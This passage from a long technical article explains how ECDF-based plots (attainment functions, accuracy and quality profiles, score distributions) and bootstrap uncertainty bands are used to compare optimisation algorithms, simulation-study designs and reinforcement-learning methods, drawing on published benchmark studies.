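The difference is easiest to see with five targets evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, at 10², 10⁻⁰·⁵, 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻⁸. For a single run, the height of the curve is then:

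| Error reached | 5 targets | 51 targets | Attainment function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 10⁻⁰·⁵ | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 10⁻²·⁹ | 40% | 49% | 49% |
| 10⁻³ | 60% | 51% | 50% |

With five targets, a run that reaches the easiest one gets 20% credit, which is too much because it has only just entered the range. The run gets too little credit just before it reaches 10⁻³.

López-Ibáñez and colleagues compared the two methods on COCO data for 211 algorithms. On average, the curves with few targets were too high, mainly because of the extra credit for the first target. The error shrank quickly as the number of targets grew. They then ranked the algorithms by the area under each curve and measured how far the ranking moved when they replaced the targets with the attainment function. On functions of ten variables, algorithms moved by an average of about 1.5 places with 5 targets, 0.5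 with 25 and 0.6 with 51, so adding targets doesn't always bring the ranking closer to the attainment function's.

An average move of 0.6 places is small among 211 algorithms, so COCO's default of 51 targets seems adequate for most comparisons, although it might not settle the order of two nearly equal algorithms. A stronger reason to use the attainment function is that it shows both the budget and the accuracy at which one algorithm is ahead. For example, on one function of ten variables, the gradient-based method BFGS did better than CMA-ES between about 50 and 3,200 evaluations, and CMA-ES did better after that. Processing 1,295 sets of results took a little over seven minutes on one processor, so computing time is not a major obstacle.

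The attainment function removes the need to choose individual targets, but the range must still be chosen. López-Ibáñez and colleagues keep COCO's limits of 10² and 10⁻⁸ and its logarithmic scale. In the example of V and W, the integral over that range is 55% for V and 40% for W. If the range ends at 10⁻² instead, the order still reverses, with 62.5% for V and 100% for W.

Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, object that equal distances on any such scale can take very different amounts of effort. They instead estimate, at each budget, the probability that one algorithm is ahead of another on a randomly chosen problem. This needs no targets or range, but it counts a narrow lead as much as a huge one. They accept that runtimes are more informative when meaningful targets exist.

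### Targets based on other algorithms

When evaluations take a lot of computation, most runs never get near 10⁻⁸, and a fixed list of target errors may be too easy on one function and too hard on another. COCO can then derive the targets from the runtimes of a reference algorithm, usually the "best 2009" composite. The experimenter chooses budgets, such as 0.5n, 1.2n, 3n, 10n and 50n evaluations. For each budget, COCO selects the easiest target that the reference algorithm needs, on average, more than that budget to reach.

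Suppose that, on a function of n = 10 variables, the reference algorithm needs 20 evaluations to reach an error of 10, 60 to reach 1 and 150 to reach 0.1. The target is then an error of 1 for a budget of 3n = 30 evaluations, and 0.1 for a budget of 10n = 100. An algorithm that reaches an error of 1 within 30 evaluations has done better than the reference on that target. On a harder function, the same budget would give an easier target.

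Hansen and colleagues think sensible budgets are easier to choose than sensible errors, but acknowledge that the targets now depend on the reference data. Results from two papers are comparable only if both used the same reference data. Within a paper, however, adding another algorithm to the plot doesn't change the targets.

The targets change with the set of algorithms if the reference data come from the plotted algorithms. Kitamura and Fukunaga (2025), in *Is Selection All You Need in Differential Evolution?*, compare variants of differential evolution, a method that creates new candidate solutions by combining old ones. For their main plot, they pool the final results of all six algorithms on each function and use the median and the two quartiles as targets. This avoids choosing target errors arbitrarily, but they warn that the plot's appearance depends on which algorithms it includes.

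In their own illustration of the method, two algorithms make two runs each. The first finishes with errors of 9 and 2, and the second with errors of 5 and 6. The median of the four errors is 5.5, so the algorithms tie with one success each. Adding a third algorithm that finishes with an error of 1 both times lowers the median to 3.5. The first algorithm still has one success, but the second now has none, even though the runs of both are unchanged.

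Kitamura and Fukunaga also test the final errors on each function for significant differences, which is a useful check on the curves. On problems with 50 variables, their new algorithm had a higher curve than its main rival, LSHADE, in the second half of the search. In the tests, however, LSHADE was significantly better on 11 functions and the new algorithm on 9. The results can differ because the tests count functions, while the curve counts runs that reached a target. A reader who saw only the curves would get a more favourable impression of the new algorithm.

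### How budget and measure changed the results for 294 implementations

In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) ran 294 algorithm implementations on COCO's 24 functions. Many of the algorithms are named after animals or natural processes, and critics suspect that some are old methods under new names. The researchers ran each implementation 50 times on each function at each size (2, 5, 10 and 20 variables), about 1.4 million runs in total. Each run had a budget of 10,000 evaluations per variable.

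The best algorithm often depended on the budget. On two functions of ten variables, a version of differential evolution was best at small budgets, but BIPOP-CMA-ES, a version of CMA-ES with restarts, overtook it as the budget grew. One implementation of L-SHADE did better at small budgets, while another implementation of the same algorithm was much more effective at large budgets on functions with many variables.

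The rankings also depended on the measure. One measure used by Vermetten and colleagues averages an algorithm's progress over all budgets up to the limit, using COCO's range of errors. By this measure, a version of BFGS was among the top three on 26 of the 96 combinations of function and number of variables, but only 14th in average shortfall from the best algorithm. JADE, a form of differential evolution, was in the top three on only 6 combinations but third in average shortfall, so it would be the better choice for someone who needs one algorithm for unknown functions. When they instead used the error at a fixed budget, some of the rankings changed.

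On one function, random search beat more than 30% of the implementations by a clear margin. Some implementations did worse than random search on every function of two variables, and Vermetten and colleagues suspect that these are faulty. They recommend including random search in every benchmark, because a new algorithm can look good when compared only with weak ones.

Here, too, the range of errors affected what the comparison could detect. On some functions with more variables, random search never got below an error of 100, the upper end of COCO's range, so it scored zero. No algorithm could score lower, so the comparison could not show which ones were worse than random search. Vermetten and colleagues therefore also calculated scores with an upper error limit of 10⁸ to count progress at much larger errors.

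## How do the curves work for accuracy in simulation studies?

Statisticians often test their methods in *simulation studies*, where they generate datasets from a process they designed, apply each method to the data, and compare the output with the known truth. The main question is usually accuracy rather than running time, so the variant of the ECDF plot used here has error on the horizontal axis.

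Most studies repeat the test under many conditions. The features that researchers vary are called *factors*, and *Tidy simulation* (2025) lists the sample size and the number of variables as common ones. Researchers run each combination of factors many times with new random data, and each repetition is called a *replicate*. Arnold and Loeppky treat each replicate of each combination as a separate problem, like those in an optimisation benchmark. A study with three functions, four sample sizes and 50 replicates would give 600 results per method, which a single curve could show.

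### Seven designs for a computer experiment

Arnold and Loeppky illustrate the plot with computer experiments, in which researchers study a physical process by running a slow program that simulates it. Because they can only run the program at a limited number of input settings, they fit a Gaussian process emulator, a statistical model that predicts the output at other settings. The choice of settings for the original runs is called the *design*. Arnold and Loeppky compare seven designs to see which gives the most accurate emulator:

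| Design | How it places the points |
|---|---|
| 1 | Latin hypercube: random, with one point in each of n equal slices of every input's range |
| 2 | Latin hypercube that keeps the closest points as far apart as possible |
| 3 | Latin hypercube with uncorrelated inputs |
| 4 | Design 2 after a cosine transformation, which moves points toward the edges |
| 5 | Design 3 after the same transformation |
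| 6 | Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly |
| 7 | Simple random sample |

The 24 test problems come from four generic functions, each in two versions and with three different numbers of inputs. For a function with d inputs, the designs have 5d, 10d or 15d points. Each design has 50 replicates for each of the 72 combinations of problem and sample size, so the study includes 3,600 emulators per design and 25,200 in total. The study measures each emulator's root mean squared error (RMSE) and largest absolute error on separate test points.

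### Putting the errors on one scale

Errors from different problems need a common scale before they can be plotted on the same axis. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) gives the example of one simulation in kilograms and another in pounds.

Arnold and Loeppky first divide each emulator's error by the error from predicting the mean output everywhere. A value of 1 means the emulator is no better than the mean, and they call anything above about 0.5 an extremely poor fit. This is a demanding standard, since an emulator with half the RMSE of the mean has removed three quarters of the squared error.

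They then take the base-10 logarithm, so 0.1 becomes −1 and 0.01 becomes −2. Each unit to the left is one more decimal digit of accuracy, and the best curve is farthest to the left.

### What the curves show for one function

For one function with ten inputs, Arnold and Loeppky draw the results both as boxplots and as ECDFs. They find no clear winner in the boxplots. At a sample size of 100, for example, they think one could argue for design 2, 3 or 6. Plotting the logarithm of the error doesn't help.

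In the ECDFs, design 2 is clearly best at sample sizes of 50 and 150, and designs 4 and 5 are clearly worse than the rest. At a sample size of 100, design 3 is best in the middle of the error range, but designs 2 and 6 do better at the high end.

The ECDF's advantage over boxplots is partly that it is easier to read. If design 2's curve is farthest left at every height, its quartiles and median are also the lowest, so the boxplots contain the same evidence, but it is harder to see. The ECDF adds more where curves cross, because it shows the error at which the order changes.

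Arnold and Loeppky also combine the three sample sizes in one plot. Larger samples give much smaller errors on this function, so the lowest third of each curve comes mostly from the samples of 150 and the highest third from the samples of 50. Vertical lines mark the approximate boundaries. The plot shows that designs 4 and 5 fall further behind as the sample grows, while design 2 has its largest advantage at small sample sizes. Readers can tell which part of the curve belongs to which sample size only because the errors from different sizes hardly overlap.

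### What the curves show for all 24 problems

The pooled plot covers all 24 problems at a sample size of 10d, with 1,200 results per design. Designs 4 and 5 are again clearly worse than the other five, which perform about equally well. The plot of the largest absolute errors leads to similar conclusions.

The plot therefore rules out two designs but doesn't identify a winner. The five similar designs include the simple random sample, so the more elaborate methods brought little overall benefit on these problems. Design 2 also no longer has the clear lead it had on the single function.

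For a third plot, Arnold and Loeppky use a different scale. In each replicate, they take the lowest RMSE of the seven designs, f\*, and calculate

F = (f − f\*) / f\*,

where f is the RMSE of the design in question. The best design has F = 0, and a design with twice the lowest error has F = 1. Since F is the ratio f/f\* minus 1, the plot is a performance profile with error in place of runtime, moved one unit to the left. It also shares that plot's dependence on the other competitors.

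Designs 4 and 5 are further from the others on this scale. The left end of the curves shows that design 6 was best in nearly 25% of cases, compared with 14% if all seven designs won equally often. On the first scale, however, it was no better overall than designs 1, 2, 3 and 7.

### When the two scales disagree

The two scales gave similar results here, but they can favour different methods. Suppose that half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and that predicting the mean gives an error of 1 on all of them. Two methods, J and L, have these errors:

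| | J | L |
|---|---|---|
| Error on easy problems | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Error on hard problems | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| F on easy problems | 1 | 0 |
| F on hard problems | 0 | 0.25 |

On the first scale, the curves cross. L is ahead at an error of 0.01, but J reaches 100% at 0.40, where L is still at 50%. A reader who mainly wants to avoid large errors would choose J. On the second scale, both curves start at 50%, but L reaches 100% at F = 0.25 and J only at F = 1. L's curve is never below J's, so L looks like the better method.

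The disagreement comes from the easy problems. J's error there is only 0.01 larger than L's, but L's error is so small that J's is twice as large. On the hard problems, L's error is 0.10 larger than J's, but this difference counts for only a quarter as much on the second scale.

However, J's curve can't dominate on one scale while L's dominates on the other. If one method stochastically dominates another, it has the lower geometric mean of the plotted ratios (F + 1 on the second scale). Each scale divides both methods' errors on a problem by the same number, so the order of their geometric means is the same on both scales.

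The first scale is easier to interpret, because "one tenth of the error of predicting the mean" has the same meaning whichever methods are compared. The second measures how much accuracy a user loses by not choosing the best method for each problem, but it can exaggerate unimportant differences. If the best method's error is one millionth of the trivial method's and another method's is one ten-thousandth, the other method has F = 99, although both predictions are excellent.

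### Should the largest errors count most?

Arnold and Loeppky argue that the high-error end of the curve matters most. On a logarithmic axis, an increase in error from 0.001 to 0.002 covers the same distance as an increase from 0.25 to 0.5. The first makes little practical difference, while the second takes an emulator from useful to barely acceptable. They therefore prefer designs 2 and 6 to design 3 at a sample size of 100, although design 3 does better in the middle of the curve.

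Comparing designs by their largest errors is sensible for users who mainly want to avoid a bad emulator. But on a pooled plot, those errors may all come from the same few functions. Each of the 24 functions contributes about 4% of the results, so the top 4% of a curve could show a single function. A few hard problems would then decide the comparison, which is also a common objection to the mean.

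*De-meaning Simulation Studies* (Lumley, Williamson and Shaw, 2026) raises nearly the opposite concern, that rare extreme results have too much influence. The paper discusses studies that test whether an estimator is approximately normally distributed at a realistic sample size. It recommends reporting the median, the median absolute deviation (a median-based measure of spread) and the share of confidence intervals that contain the true value.

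In one example, four methods estimate the effect of an exposure on a rare outcome in 2,500 simulated datasets, each with 12,000 observations and a lot of missing data. One method, inverse probability weighting, gave an unreasonably large estimate in 4.1% of the datasets. Its mean bias was −0.23, but its median bias was only −0.10. The standard deviation of its estimates was 2.22, while their median absolute deviation was 0.91. Another method, generalised raking, failed to produce an estimate in 13% of the datasets.

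An ECDF of the absolute errors would show both the typical results and the failures. The curve for inverse probability weighting would have a long, slow rise at the top because of extreme estimates. The curve for generalised raking would level off at 87% if the denominator included all 2,500 datasets. Readers could then decide how much the failures matter. They may matter little for Lumley and colleagues' purpose, but a great deal to someone who has to rely on a single estimate.

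### What pooling hides

As with COCO's pooled curves, very different patterns of failure can give almost the same height. A design that fails in all 50 replicates of one function has 50 failures among its 1,200 pooled results, while one that fails in two replicates of each of the 24 functions has 48. A user could avoid the first kind of failure by choosing another design for that type of function, but could not avoid the second kind this way.

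The 1,200 results also contain less information than 1,200 independent results would. The 24 problems come from only four generic functions, and more replicates don't add new ones. Arnold and Loeppky made the replicates by permuting the columns of one original design, which assigns the columns of values to different inputs but leaves the distances between the points unchanged. If the original random sample spread its points unusually well, so did all 50 of its replicates. The good result for simple random sampling may therefore be partly due to luck, and drawing a new sample for each replicate would be a stronger test.

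The plots don't show uncertainty either. Bartoš and colleagues note that simulation studies rarely report how much their results would vary with new random data. Arnold and Loeppky are wary of significance tests because, with enough replicates, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. That is a good reason to look at the size of a difference, but size alone doesn't show whether the small gaps between the five leading designs would persist on other functions.

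In reply to the objection about pooling, Arnold and Loeppky say that researchers can still draw separate curves for individual functions, as they do for one of their own. This answers the objection in principle, but separate plots for every function and sample size would mean 72 plots, and they propose the ECDF partly to avoid long series of plots. A reasonable compromise is to publish the pooled plot with separate curves for any functions on which the order changes.

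Researchers can also decide which results to pool by asking what users know when they choose a method. Bartoš and colleagues distinguish features that users can observe, such as the sample size and the share of missing values, from those they can't, such as why the values are missing. Results for different sample sizes then belong in separate plots, while results for different causes of missing data can share one. COCO similarly separates problems by their number of variables. By this standard, Arnold and Loeppky were right to fix the sample size at 10d in the pooled plots, but they could also have separated the results for the three numbers of inputs.

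Pooling also gives more weight to whatever the study includes most often. Bartoš and colleagues warn that adding many redundant conditions can distort an average, and the same is true of a pooled ECDF. If a study has ten variations of one function and one of another, the first function gets ten elevenths of the weight.

### Accuracy profiles

Optimisation researchers use a similar plot when every algorithm has the same budget. In the *accuracy profile* described by Beiranvand and colleagues, the horizontal axis shows how many digits of accuracy an algorithm gained during the run:

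digits = −log₁₀[(f(x) − f\*) / (f(x0) − f\*)].

Here x0 is the starting point, x is the final point, and f\* is the true minimum. If the starting error is 100 and the final error is 0.01, the algorithm has gained four digits. The starting error plays the same role as the error from predicting the mean in Arnold and Loeppky's first scale.

The height of the curve at k is the fraction of problems on which the algorithm gained at least k digits. The curve therefore falls from left to right, and the best one is farthest to the right. In an example with four methods from Beiranvand and colleagues, one method gained five digits on almost every problem and six on about 75%, while none of the others gained six on more than half. But only one of those others reached 12 digits on a substantial share of the problems, so it may suit a user who needs very high accuracy.

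An algorithm that finds the exact minimum gains infinitely many digits of accuracy, so researchers cap the number, typically at about 16. The cap matters more when the true minimum is unknown and researchers use the best value any algorithm found instead. For each problem, at least one algorithm then has a measured error of exactly zero and receives the maximum number of digits, however poor its solution is.

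Accuracy profiles can mislead if the algorithms use different numbers of evaluations. Suppose one algorithm gains a digit every 300 evaluations and stops after 900, while another gains one every 2,000 and stops after 10,000. The plot shows three digits for the first and five for the second, even though the second had gained less than half a digit after 900 evaluations, when the first stopped.

### Quality profiles

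Fasano and colleagues proposed a related plot in July 2026, which they call a *quality profile*. It uses the same test as a data profile, with the same default for fL, but fixes the runs and varies the tolerance τ:

Q(τ) = (number of problems with f(x) − fL ≤ τ(f(x0) − fL)) / (number of problems).

The curve's height at τ = 0 is the fraction of problems on which an algorithm found the best value of all the algorithms compared. At τ = 0.001, it is the fraction on which the algorithm reduced the starting error at least a thousandfold.

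A thousandfold reduction is a gain of three digits, so Q(0.001) equals the height of an accuracy profile at three digits if both use the same reference value. Apart from the cap, the two plots contain the same information and are mirror images on a logarithmic axis. Each height is also the level at which a data profile with that tolerance would flatten out, as long as both plots use the same runs and the same fL.

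Fasano and colleagues also define a *strong* version for algorithms that finish close together. It replaces f(x0) with the worst final value of any compared algorithm. Suppose the starting value is 1,000,000 and two algorithms finish at 1 and 2. In the ordinary version, the second algorithm passes at a tolerance τ of about one millionth, so the two look almost equal. In the strong version, it passes only at τ = 1. The strong version makes small differences visible, but the second algorithm would also pass only at τ = 1 if it had finished at 1.001.

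Another option is to stretch either axis by raising its values to a power. Stretching the horizontal axis can separate crowded curves. If the vertical axis is stretched, a curve's height is no longer the fraction of problems solved, and Fasano and colleagues warn that this can mislead readers.

The first test compared four optimisers on 166 problems with 1,000 to 10,000 variables. TRON, which uses second derivatives, found the best value most often, and CG+ had slightly fewer failures than the others. But each optimiser followed its own stopping rule instead of a common budget. TRON stopped when every component of the gradient was at most 10⁻⁵. CG+ multiplied this limit by 1 + |f|, so at a function value of one million it could stop with a gradient component as large as 10. Some of TRON's advantage may therefore come from stopping later.

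A second test avoids this problem by giving seven derivative-free algorithms the same budgets, from 250 to 1,000 evaluations per variable, on 145 problems. NEWUOA typically found more accurate solutions than the pattern-search algorithms, even with the smallest budget. The pattern-search algorithms made faster progress at first but had difficulty reaching high accuracy. Here the quality profile adds to a data profile by showing in one plot how the comparison depends on the accuracy required.

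### What recent guidance recommends

ECDF plots haven't become standard in simulation studies, and recent guidance mostly recommends other displays. Lumley and colleagues propose three robust summaries, while Bartoš and colleagues suggest ranks or relative scores, possibly on a leaderboard that shows the minimum, maximum, mean and median. An earlier tutorial, *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), presents its example in a table, with the uncertainty of each number in parentheses. It also uses a *lollipop plot*, which shows each estimate with its confidence interval.

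Fernández-García, Vallejo-Seco and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal of an alternative way of reporting the results*, share Arnold and Loeppky's concern about averages. They examine a study with 4,500 conditions, published as six tables. Every figure in the tables was an average over 15 conditions, so readers couldn't tell whether a result held in all 15. Fernández-García and colleagues propose adding the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) to each average. This shows how much the results vary, but not whether one condition or many caused the variation.

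Two chapters of an online textbook by Miratrix and Pustejovsky favour graphs over tables. One of them, *Building good visualizations*, recommends small plots side by side, one for each combination of important factors, with boxplots for the remaining conditions, to find out when a method works. In the chapter's example, which compares three ways of analysing trials that randomise whole schools, linear regression is biased only if school sizes vary and the treatment effect depends on size. A pooled ECDF would show that some of its results were poor, but not that this combination was the reason. *Clinical Trial Simulation*, a 2026 guide to simulating complex trials, also discusses plotting performance against the factor that varies, and advises marking the tested values clearly because a line between them is only an approximation.

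The other chapter, *Exploring and presenting simulation results*, comes closer to Arnold and Loeppky's approach. It compares 17 methods for estimating how treatment effects differ between individuals, using 324 scenarios. In each scenario, it divides each method's error by the median error across methods, then draws a boxplot of each method's 324 ratios. An ECDF of the same ratios would also show the fraction of scenarios in which a method's error was, for example, more than twice the median, which a boxplot doesn't show.

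## How much would the curves change with other runs or other problems?

Repeating the runs behind an ECDF plot or choosing other test problems would change the curves slightly. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that operate apps through the screen, separates these two kinds of variation because variation between runs shows how reliably an agent solves a given problem, while variation between problems shows how well it copes with different ones.

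Suppose algorithms S and U each make 10 runs on 20 problems. At some budget, S has solved ten of the problems in every run and the other ten in none, while U has solved every problem in five of its ten runs, so both curves are at 50%. New runs would leave S's curve where it is, but a new set of problems could move it a lot. U's curve would move by about the same amount with new runs as with new problems, and by less than S's curve could move with new problems.

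### Resampling runs and resampling problems

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a curve would change with other runs or problems, using only the recorded results. It draws random samples from these results with replacement, so the same result can appear more than once in a sample. The experimenter redraws the curve for each of several thousand samples. At each budget, the middle 95% of the heights form a band around the original curve.

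The meaning of the band depends on what the experimenter draws:

- *Stratified resampling* keeps all 20 problems and draws ten runs from the ten recorded on each. The band shows how far the curve might move if the algorithm ran again on the same problems.
- *Two-level resampling* first draws 20 problems from the 20 and then draws ten runs within each. The band shows how far the curve might move with new runs on other problems of the same kind.

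For S and U, the bands have roughly these widths:

| What is resampled | S | U |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within each problem | 50% ± 0 | 50% ± 7 |
| Problems, then runs | 50% ± 22 | 50% ± 7 |
| All 200 results as one pool | 50% ± 7 | 50% ± 7 |

The last row treats every run as an independent coin flip, which gives the wrong answer to both questions for S. D'Oro and colleagues warn against this because tasks in the same app share screens and menus, so an agent tends to succeed or fail on them together. In their simulations, intervals that ignored this dependence could miss the true value more than half the time.

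Two-level resampling assumes that the problems resemble a random sample from a larger population. D'Oro and colleagues didn't choose the 15 apps in their benchmark at random, so they keep the apps fixed and resample only the levels below them. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) resamples the test items within each task, which shows how the scores of already trained models might change with other items.

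The same paper warns that two algorithms can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Suppose one algorithm solves 12 of 20 problems in every run, and another solves ten of those 12. Resampling the problems gives each curve a band of a little over 20 percentage points on either side, so the bands overlap heavily. But the first algorithm solves at least as many problems as the second in every sample. An interval for the *difference*, calculated from the same samples for both, runs from 0 to 25 points.

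### Five algorithms with 100 runs each

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues brought bootstrap bands and curves of this kind into reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Five training runs on each of more than 50 Atari video games can take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor, so researchers usually made three to ten runs per game.

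To test whether that was enough, they trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows only two to three hours of play per game. They converted every result to a *normalised score*, where 0 is the level of random play and 1 is the level of an average human. They then drew smaller sets from the 100 runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs might have reported.

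The usual summary was the median over games of the average score on each game. Estimating it reliably took about 50 to 100 runs. When one algorithm's scores were artificially raised to 25% above another's, it took 25 runs to support a claim of improvement using the median, and for a 10% advantage it took 100. Even with 100 runs, two sets of runs from the same algorithm could appear to differ by 20%. Published medians, based on five runs each, had ranked OTR above DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER is better.

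Medians from a few runs are also biased, so they can be wrong even on average. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0.5 on one game and 1 on another, while on a third it scores 0 or 3 with equal probability. Its true averages are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the true median is 1. With a single run per game, however, the median is 0.5 half the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.75. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, over a third of SPR's average advantage of 0.08 over a version of DrQ.

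Some errors were unrelated to the number of runs. For example, CURL's published score used the maximum reached during evaluation instead of the result at the end of training. When DER was scored the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published figure, and Agarwal and colleagues found strong evidence that DER is better.

### Score distributions and the interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a curve they call a *score distribution*. If every game has the same number of runs, its height at a score τ is

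F(τ) = (number of runs with a normalised score above τ) / (number of runs).

The curve is one minus the ECDF of the scores, so it falls from left to right, and higher is better. The band around it comes from a stratified bootstrap. With 26 games and ten runs per game, the band can extend at most about 6 percentage points above and below the curve. With three runs per game, the limit is about 11 points. The band's confidence level applies to each score separately, so the true curve is more likely to fall outside the band somewhere than at any particular score.

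They also call this curve a "performance profile", but unlike Dolan and Moré's plot, it shows scores between fixed reference points instead of ratios to the best competitor. Adding or removing an algorithm therefore doesn't change the other curves.

An older alternative first averages the runs on each game and then plots the fraction of games whose average exceeds τ. That curve depends on how many runs go into each average. Take a game on which an algorithm scores 0 or 2 with equal probability, and read both curves at τ = 0.9:

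| Runs on the game | Expected contribution to the score distribution | Chance that the game's average exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Very many | 50% | 100% |

The score distribution estimates the same quantity regardless of the number of runs. It is also steadier than the curve of averages. With 26 games and ten runs per game, one extreme run can move the score distribution by at most 1/260 at any score, but it can move the curve of averages by up to 1/26. The score distribution suits a user who will train an algorithm once and wants to know the chance of a good result.

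To summarize results in a single number, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.4 and 13, the mean is 2, almost entirely because of the last run. The median is 0.3, and the interquartile mean is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9)/4 = 0.4. The interquartile mean is not dominated by a few results, which is what makes the mean unreliable, and it needs far fewer runs than the median of game averages to detect a given improvement.

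The interquartile mean ignores failures because it discards the lowest quarter of scores. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that this can remove whole tasks, not just unlucky runs. If an algorithm's lowest scores all come from the same six of 26 games, every run on those games is discarded, so its performance there could drop to zero without changing the result. On one measure in *SUN* (2026), one version of a learning method ranks second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. Some of its runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean discarded them.

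In principle, the score distribution shows these failures, but *Performance Asymmetry* adds that the wide range of Atari scores draws attention to the high end of the plot and hides what happens below human level. A second plot restricted to scores below 1 would solve this problem.

### More intervals, but still few runs

The methods are now common in reinforcement learning research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap as its main measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) draws 50,000 bootstrap samples for its results on 56 Atari games, but has only three runs per game.

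That many samples make the calculation stable, but they don't make up for having few runs. Three runs drawn with replacement can form only ten different combinations. If all three succeed on a problem, so does every resampled run, and the bootstrap shows no uncertainty for that problem. The *Wilson interval*, which D'Oro and colleagues use for individual success rates, would range from 44% to 100%. Pooling many games helps, but Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were still too narrow with three runs per game and became good at about ten.

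*CRAX* (2026), a paper on a fast simulator for training robots to act safely, measured how quickly uncertainty falls with more runs, using 20 training runs of every method on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and further runs narrowed it only slightly. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three happened to agree. A narrow interval from a few runs is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is reliable.

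How many runs are enough also depends on the size of the difference. With the usual conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each algorithm needs about

15.7 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, applies this calculation to its own standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, and almost nobody makes that many runs.

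*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is unusually clear about what uncertainty its intervals cover. They describe variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, and the paper states that they don't include the uncertainty from sampling new problems.

### How results vary over 100 training runs

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, examined variation between runs outside reinforcement learning. In 186 experiments on image classification and time series forecasting, they trained each neural network 100 times, for 18,600 runs. They changed only the random seed, which sets the network's initial values and the order of the training data. They kept the software and type of hardware the same, so the results exclude variation from those sources.

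Tests on 122 of the resulting distributions rejected normality for 71, including 59 of 94 in forecasting but only 12 of 28 in image classification. The departures were substantial in 39 cases, 37 of them in forecasting. After correction for multiple tests, the evidence for a systematic departure held only for forecasting.

Bad runs matter most for a benchmark. Coakley and Gundersen counted a run as an outlier if it lay more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the nearer quartile. If runs were normally distributed, about 0.35% would be outliers on each side.

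| Outliers per 100 runs | Image classification | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually bad | 1.0 | 2.83 |
| Unusually good | 0.86 | 0.36 |

If 2.83% of runs are unusually bad, about 87% of experiments with five runs would contain none of them. The bootstrap can't draw a bad run that never occurred, so the band around a curve from such an experiment would understate how bad the worst results can be.

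A good average doesn't rule out this risk. In forecasting, networks with lower average error also tended to vary less, but the correlation was moderate (0.42). In image classification, there was no significant relationship. Longer training sometimes reduced the variation and sometimes increased it. For ResNet20, an image classifier, the gap between the best and worst accuracy shrank from 11 percentage points after 10 passes through the data to 1.2 after 200. For Autoformer, a forecasting network, the range of errors tripled between the first and the tenth pass.

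### Putting the variation into the curve

A performance profile based on one average runtime per problem hides variation between runs. In *Probabilistic Performance Profiles for the Experimental Evaluation of Stochastic Algorithms*, Barreto, Bernardino and Barbosa (2010) replace each average with a probability. They divide an algorithm's runtime on a problem by the lowest *mean* runtime of any compared algorithm on that problem, which gives a random ratio R. The curve's height at x is the probability that R ≤ x, averaged over all problems.

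Suppose an algorithm's ratio on some problem has a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary profile of averages counts the problem as a failure at x = 2. If the ratio is normally distributed, the probabilistic profile counts it as 42% of a success. If the mean were 1.9 instead, the ordinary profile would count a full success and the probabilistic profile 58% of one. A small change in the mean therefore doesn't make the probabilistic curve jump.

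Barreto and colleagues applied this method to 15 algorithms from the 2009 workshop that also supplied COCO's "best 2009" results, using 24 functions of 40 variables. At a ratio of 10, the method separated two algorithms with identical heights and reversed the order of another two. It needs only means and standard deviations, so it works with published tables.

However, the normal distribution can be a poor model of cost. In one illustration, an algorithm has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 on some problems, which implies a 42% chance of a negative cost. Researchers who have the individual runs can instead use the observed fraction of runs with R ≤ x. With either method, the curve includes the variation between runs but has no uncertainty band to show how accurately the experiment measured that variation.

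*Evaluating and Comparing Simulation-Optimization Algorithms*, by Eckman, Henderson and Shashaani, describes another source of noise. In simulation optimisation, even the quality of a finished solution is uncertain, because the function, such as the expected cost of a rule for restocking a warehouse, is an average over random simulations. An algorithm picks the solution that looked best in its own simulations, and that solution probably got lucky, so the algorithm's estimate of it is too favourable.

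They therefore run each algorithm M times on a problem, then evaluate every solution it recommended with N fresh simulations. As in a data profile, a run has solved the problem once it has closed a chosen share of the gap between the starting point and the best known solution. Their *solvability profile* shows, for each fraction of the budget, the share of runs that have solved the problem, averaged over all problems.

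The bootstrap follows the same two stages. It draws M runs with replacement, draws N of the fresh simulations for each solution in those runs, and recalculates the profile. It also redraws the simulations of the starting point and the best known solution. Because the bootstrap doesn't resample problems, the band applies only to the problems in the experiment.

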